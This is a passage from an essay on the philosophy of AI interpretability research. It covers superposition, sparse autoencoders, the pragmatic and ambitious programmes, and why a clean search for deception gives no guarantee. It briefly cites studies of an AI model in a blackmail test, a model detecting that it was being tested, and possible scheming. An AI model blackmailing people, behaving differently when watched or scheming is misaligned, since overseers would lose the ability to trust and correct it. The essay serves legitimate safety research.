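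Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, which applies criteria from the philosophy of science to interpretability, calls superposition a validated theory that still lacks a confirmed instance in a real model. It accepts that the hypothesis is falsifiable and that experiments confirm it in toy models, but says that SAEs could work for reasons other than superposition. *Mech Interp Lacks Good Paradigms* judges the superposition and linear representation hypotheses by whether they explain a wide range of phenomena and lead to informative new experiments, and argues that both fall short.

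Early work on image networks found many large-scale patterns, such as arrangements of neurons that repeat within a network. According to a 2023 essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability series, superposition has also made similar structure much harder to find in language models. This explanation could be true, and Lakatos's test applies to it. If superposition hides the patterns, they should become easier to see in weight-sparse models, or when researchers study latents instead of neurons. If they don't, superposition was probably the wrong explanation.

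Queloz mentions that the French philosopher d'Alembert drew a version of this distinction in the eighteenth century. D'Alembert rejected the "spirit of system", which forces the world into a ready-made scheme, and recommended a "systematic spirit", which draws its principles from careful study. It is hard for researchers to tell which of the two guides their own work. A practical safeguard is to write down, before running an experiment, which result would count against the assumption of order.

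### What the practical record shows

Kant's argument concerned a search that people can't give up, because they need empirical concepts to think. SAEs aren't necessary in this way, and a developer can instead test a model's behaviour, change the model by further training or ask it to explain itself. If these methods work as well as SAEs, the assumption of readable features isn't indispensable, and researchers may do better to drop it.

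Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think researchers should mostly drop the assumption of order. They compare networks to the weather and to minds, complex systems that scientists don't explain from the smallest parts up. They also note that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind may be a paragraph, less than a kilobyte, which would mean compression by a factor of about a billion. If such a short explanation existed, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model. And whatever the explanation omits will tend to be rare cases, where the risks often lie.

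This is a good argument against a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model, which few researchers expect. It is weaker against explanations of particular behaviours. The trigonometric method for modular addition is short, although it took many experiments to find. A short account of how a model picks singular or plural verbs wouldn't imply that the model is needlessly large, because the account couldn't replace the model. The point about rare cases is more serious, especially for safety.

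Their second argument is the record. They say that interpretability has produced a decade of excitement and roughly no returns:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. A 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers set whole layers of the network to random values.
- In 2023, a team at DeepMind studied Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, they found a group of components involved in one task, but these performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
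- Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' messages. They did worse than a simple baseline, and in March 2025 DeepMind announced that it was giving this research lower priority.

These failures don't all bear on readable features. Saliency maps highlight parts of an input rather than describe the features inside the network. The Chinchilla result is a partial success, and it is consistent with the components having a narrower role than the team first thought. The SAE result matters most, because a list of readable features should help to find a known danger in a user's message. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, which favours methods built to detect that one property. SAEs have a better chance when nobody knows in advance which feature matters.

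Labels also cause problems in practice. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Anthropic's findings on extracting and steering features. Its title refers to a failed label, a feature labeled "coffee" that activates on coffins.

Interpretability research has also had successes. In the blackmail test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic researchers learned something from the model's internals that its answers didn't show. They didn't need a complete list of features or a proof that the rest of the model is readable.

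Hendrycks and Hiscott still support studying a model's internals, but they prefer representation engineering, in which researchers look for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and alter those patterns to change the model's behaviour. They report using it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. One of their arguments for it is that models often behave much the same after researchers delete entire layers, so single components may reveal little.

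But this is also a search for order. Someone who strengthens a pattern for honesty assumes that honesty has a reasonably stable pattern in the network. So the disagreement is largely about which level to study. Williams and colleagues answer the charge of reductionism by saying that mechanisms exist at many levels, and that a mechanistic approach doesn't have to treat the lower ones as more real. One reader of the essay described an experiment that combines the two approaches, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained further on the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius. Removing single features did almost nothing in 13 of 15 cases. The reader then grouped features that were active together, and three of the five groups had between two and seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is an informal report about one small model, but the result is what one would expect if single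 features were too small a unit.

People can work on AI safety without assuming that every feature is readable, so this part of Kant's argument doesn't carry over. But studying a model's internals does require assuming some kind of order. Even a probe works only if the property it detects leaves a regular trace in the activations.

### The pragmatic turn and its critics

The Google DeepMind team that reported the disappointing SAE results changed its approach. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had once hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in late 2025, describes a move towards problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe. The team measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a later goal and can be tested on today's models. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting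 a model, training a probe or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something more complicated only when those fail.

*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites research at Anthropic on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested. Simply steering the activations worked better than complex methods. Steering still uses a direction in activation space, so the example weakens the case for complex methods more than the case for linear features.

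The pragmatic approach leaves room for curiosity. The team says exploratory work can be very effective but can also get stuck, so it advises researchers to set a time limit and then validate what they found on a proxy task. This advice supplies the stopping rule that Kant's account lacks. For example, a researcher can assume for three months that a model has a readable feature for flattery, then check whether the candidate feature she found improves the detection of flattery in new conversations. If it doesn't, her search didn't find a useful candidate, but such a feature may still exist.

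Some critics think that doing well on proxy tasks will replace understanding as the goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has to compete on the same scores as simpler methods, despite having overhead that they don't. The work that survives is then whatever scored well, even if nobody learned from it how the model works. This is a fair worry about research whose benefits come late. For example, a list of chemical elements would have been little help with most practical tasks before chemists knew how elements combine.

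*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal of full understanding, mainly by comparing it to fixing software. A programmer who adds print statements learns a little from each run and can easily form a wrong picture, while one who steps through the program with a debugger often discovers several mistaken assumptions at once. The essay suggests that full understanding would bring similar gains when two hypotheses about a model predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming. It also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working on a different kind of model.

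The essay argues that this goal is specific enough to measure. For instance, researchers can test a set of labels by using each label to predict its feature's activations, replacing the real activations with the predictions, and checking whether the model performs as well as before. This is much stricter than the usual label test, because every error in a label can affect the model's output. But according to the essay, all existing methods score exactly zero on the strongest tests available, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones.

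A sceptic in the comments replies that the goal is probably impossible, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold it all. The sceptic then considers a smaller goal, that a person with enough time could answer any particular question about a model. Even this fails if the answer must be certain, because the person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would change the answer. Networks sometimes have such structure. In self-repair, other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one part, so an important part can look useless. If researchers settle for answers that are merely more reliable than those of other methods, the sceptic doubts that "ambitious" is still the right word.

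The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. The sceptic wants most of the ambitious projects to continue, partly because they may apply better to future systems, and the essay concedes that full understanding might not be possible. In Kant's terms, the essay uses complete understanding as a regulative ideal, which is defensible as long as nobody counts on reaching it. The sceptic mainly objects to offering an appealing goal in place of an argument that it can be achieved, which is close to Guyer's objection to Kant.

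### Why a guarantee needs more than a rule

A rule of inquiry can't establish that a model is safe. If a developer searches for deception as if the model's features were readable and finds nothing, following that rule is no evidence that the search could have detected deception.

Nanda has largely given up on guarantees of this kind. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he says he doesn't see a realistic world in which researchers understand enough for robust guarantees. He aims instead to pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, and to combine this with other techniques.

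Some arithmetic shows what such a search is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful concept. A search that covers 90% of concepts and works 90% of the time would find it with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, if harmful concepts are as easy to find as others. If the search never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the remaining risk is

(0.1 × 0.19) / (0.1 × 0.19 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02.

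The risk has fallen from 10% to about 2%, which is useful but no guarantee. If there is only an even chance that people could recognise the harmful concept, the chance of finding it drops to about 0.4, and the risk after a clean search is about 6%. If people could never recognise it, the risk stays at 10%. The researchers do the same work in all three cases, but the value of their result depends on whether the features are in fact readable, and adopting readability as a rule does not change that.

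Charbel criticized the plan to check every feature earlier, in *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, arguing that using interpretability to audit a model for deception is out of reach and that the proposal to list every type of feature is very poorly specified. A list can support a guarantee only if researchers know it is complete.

Mathematical theory might eventually provide the guarantee that a search can't. But Simon and colleagues say that the emerging theory of deep learning mostly aims to predict average behaviour accurately rather than to set strict limits on the worst case. Predicting the average reveals little about a feature that is active once in ten billion tokens. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* does aim at the worst case, but it treats a decomposition into causal mechanisms as an approximation. To get a guarantee from an approximation,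 researchers would also need a limit on its error that holds for inputs nobody has tried.

The order in a network might also be local rather than global. A mathematician who commented on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether researchers might find a valid explanation for each small region of the data but none that covers all of it. Their search for order would then have succeeded in every region they examined, but to vouch for the model, they would still need to know that the regions cover every input it will receive and which explanation applies where two regions overlap.
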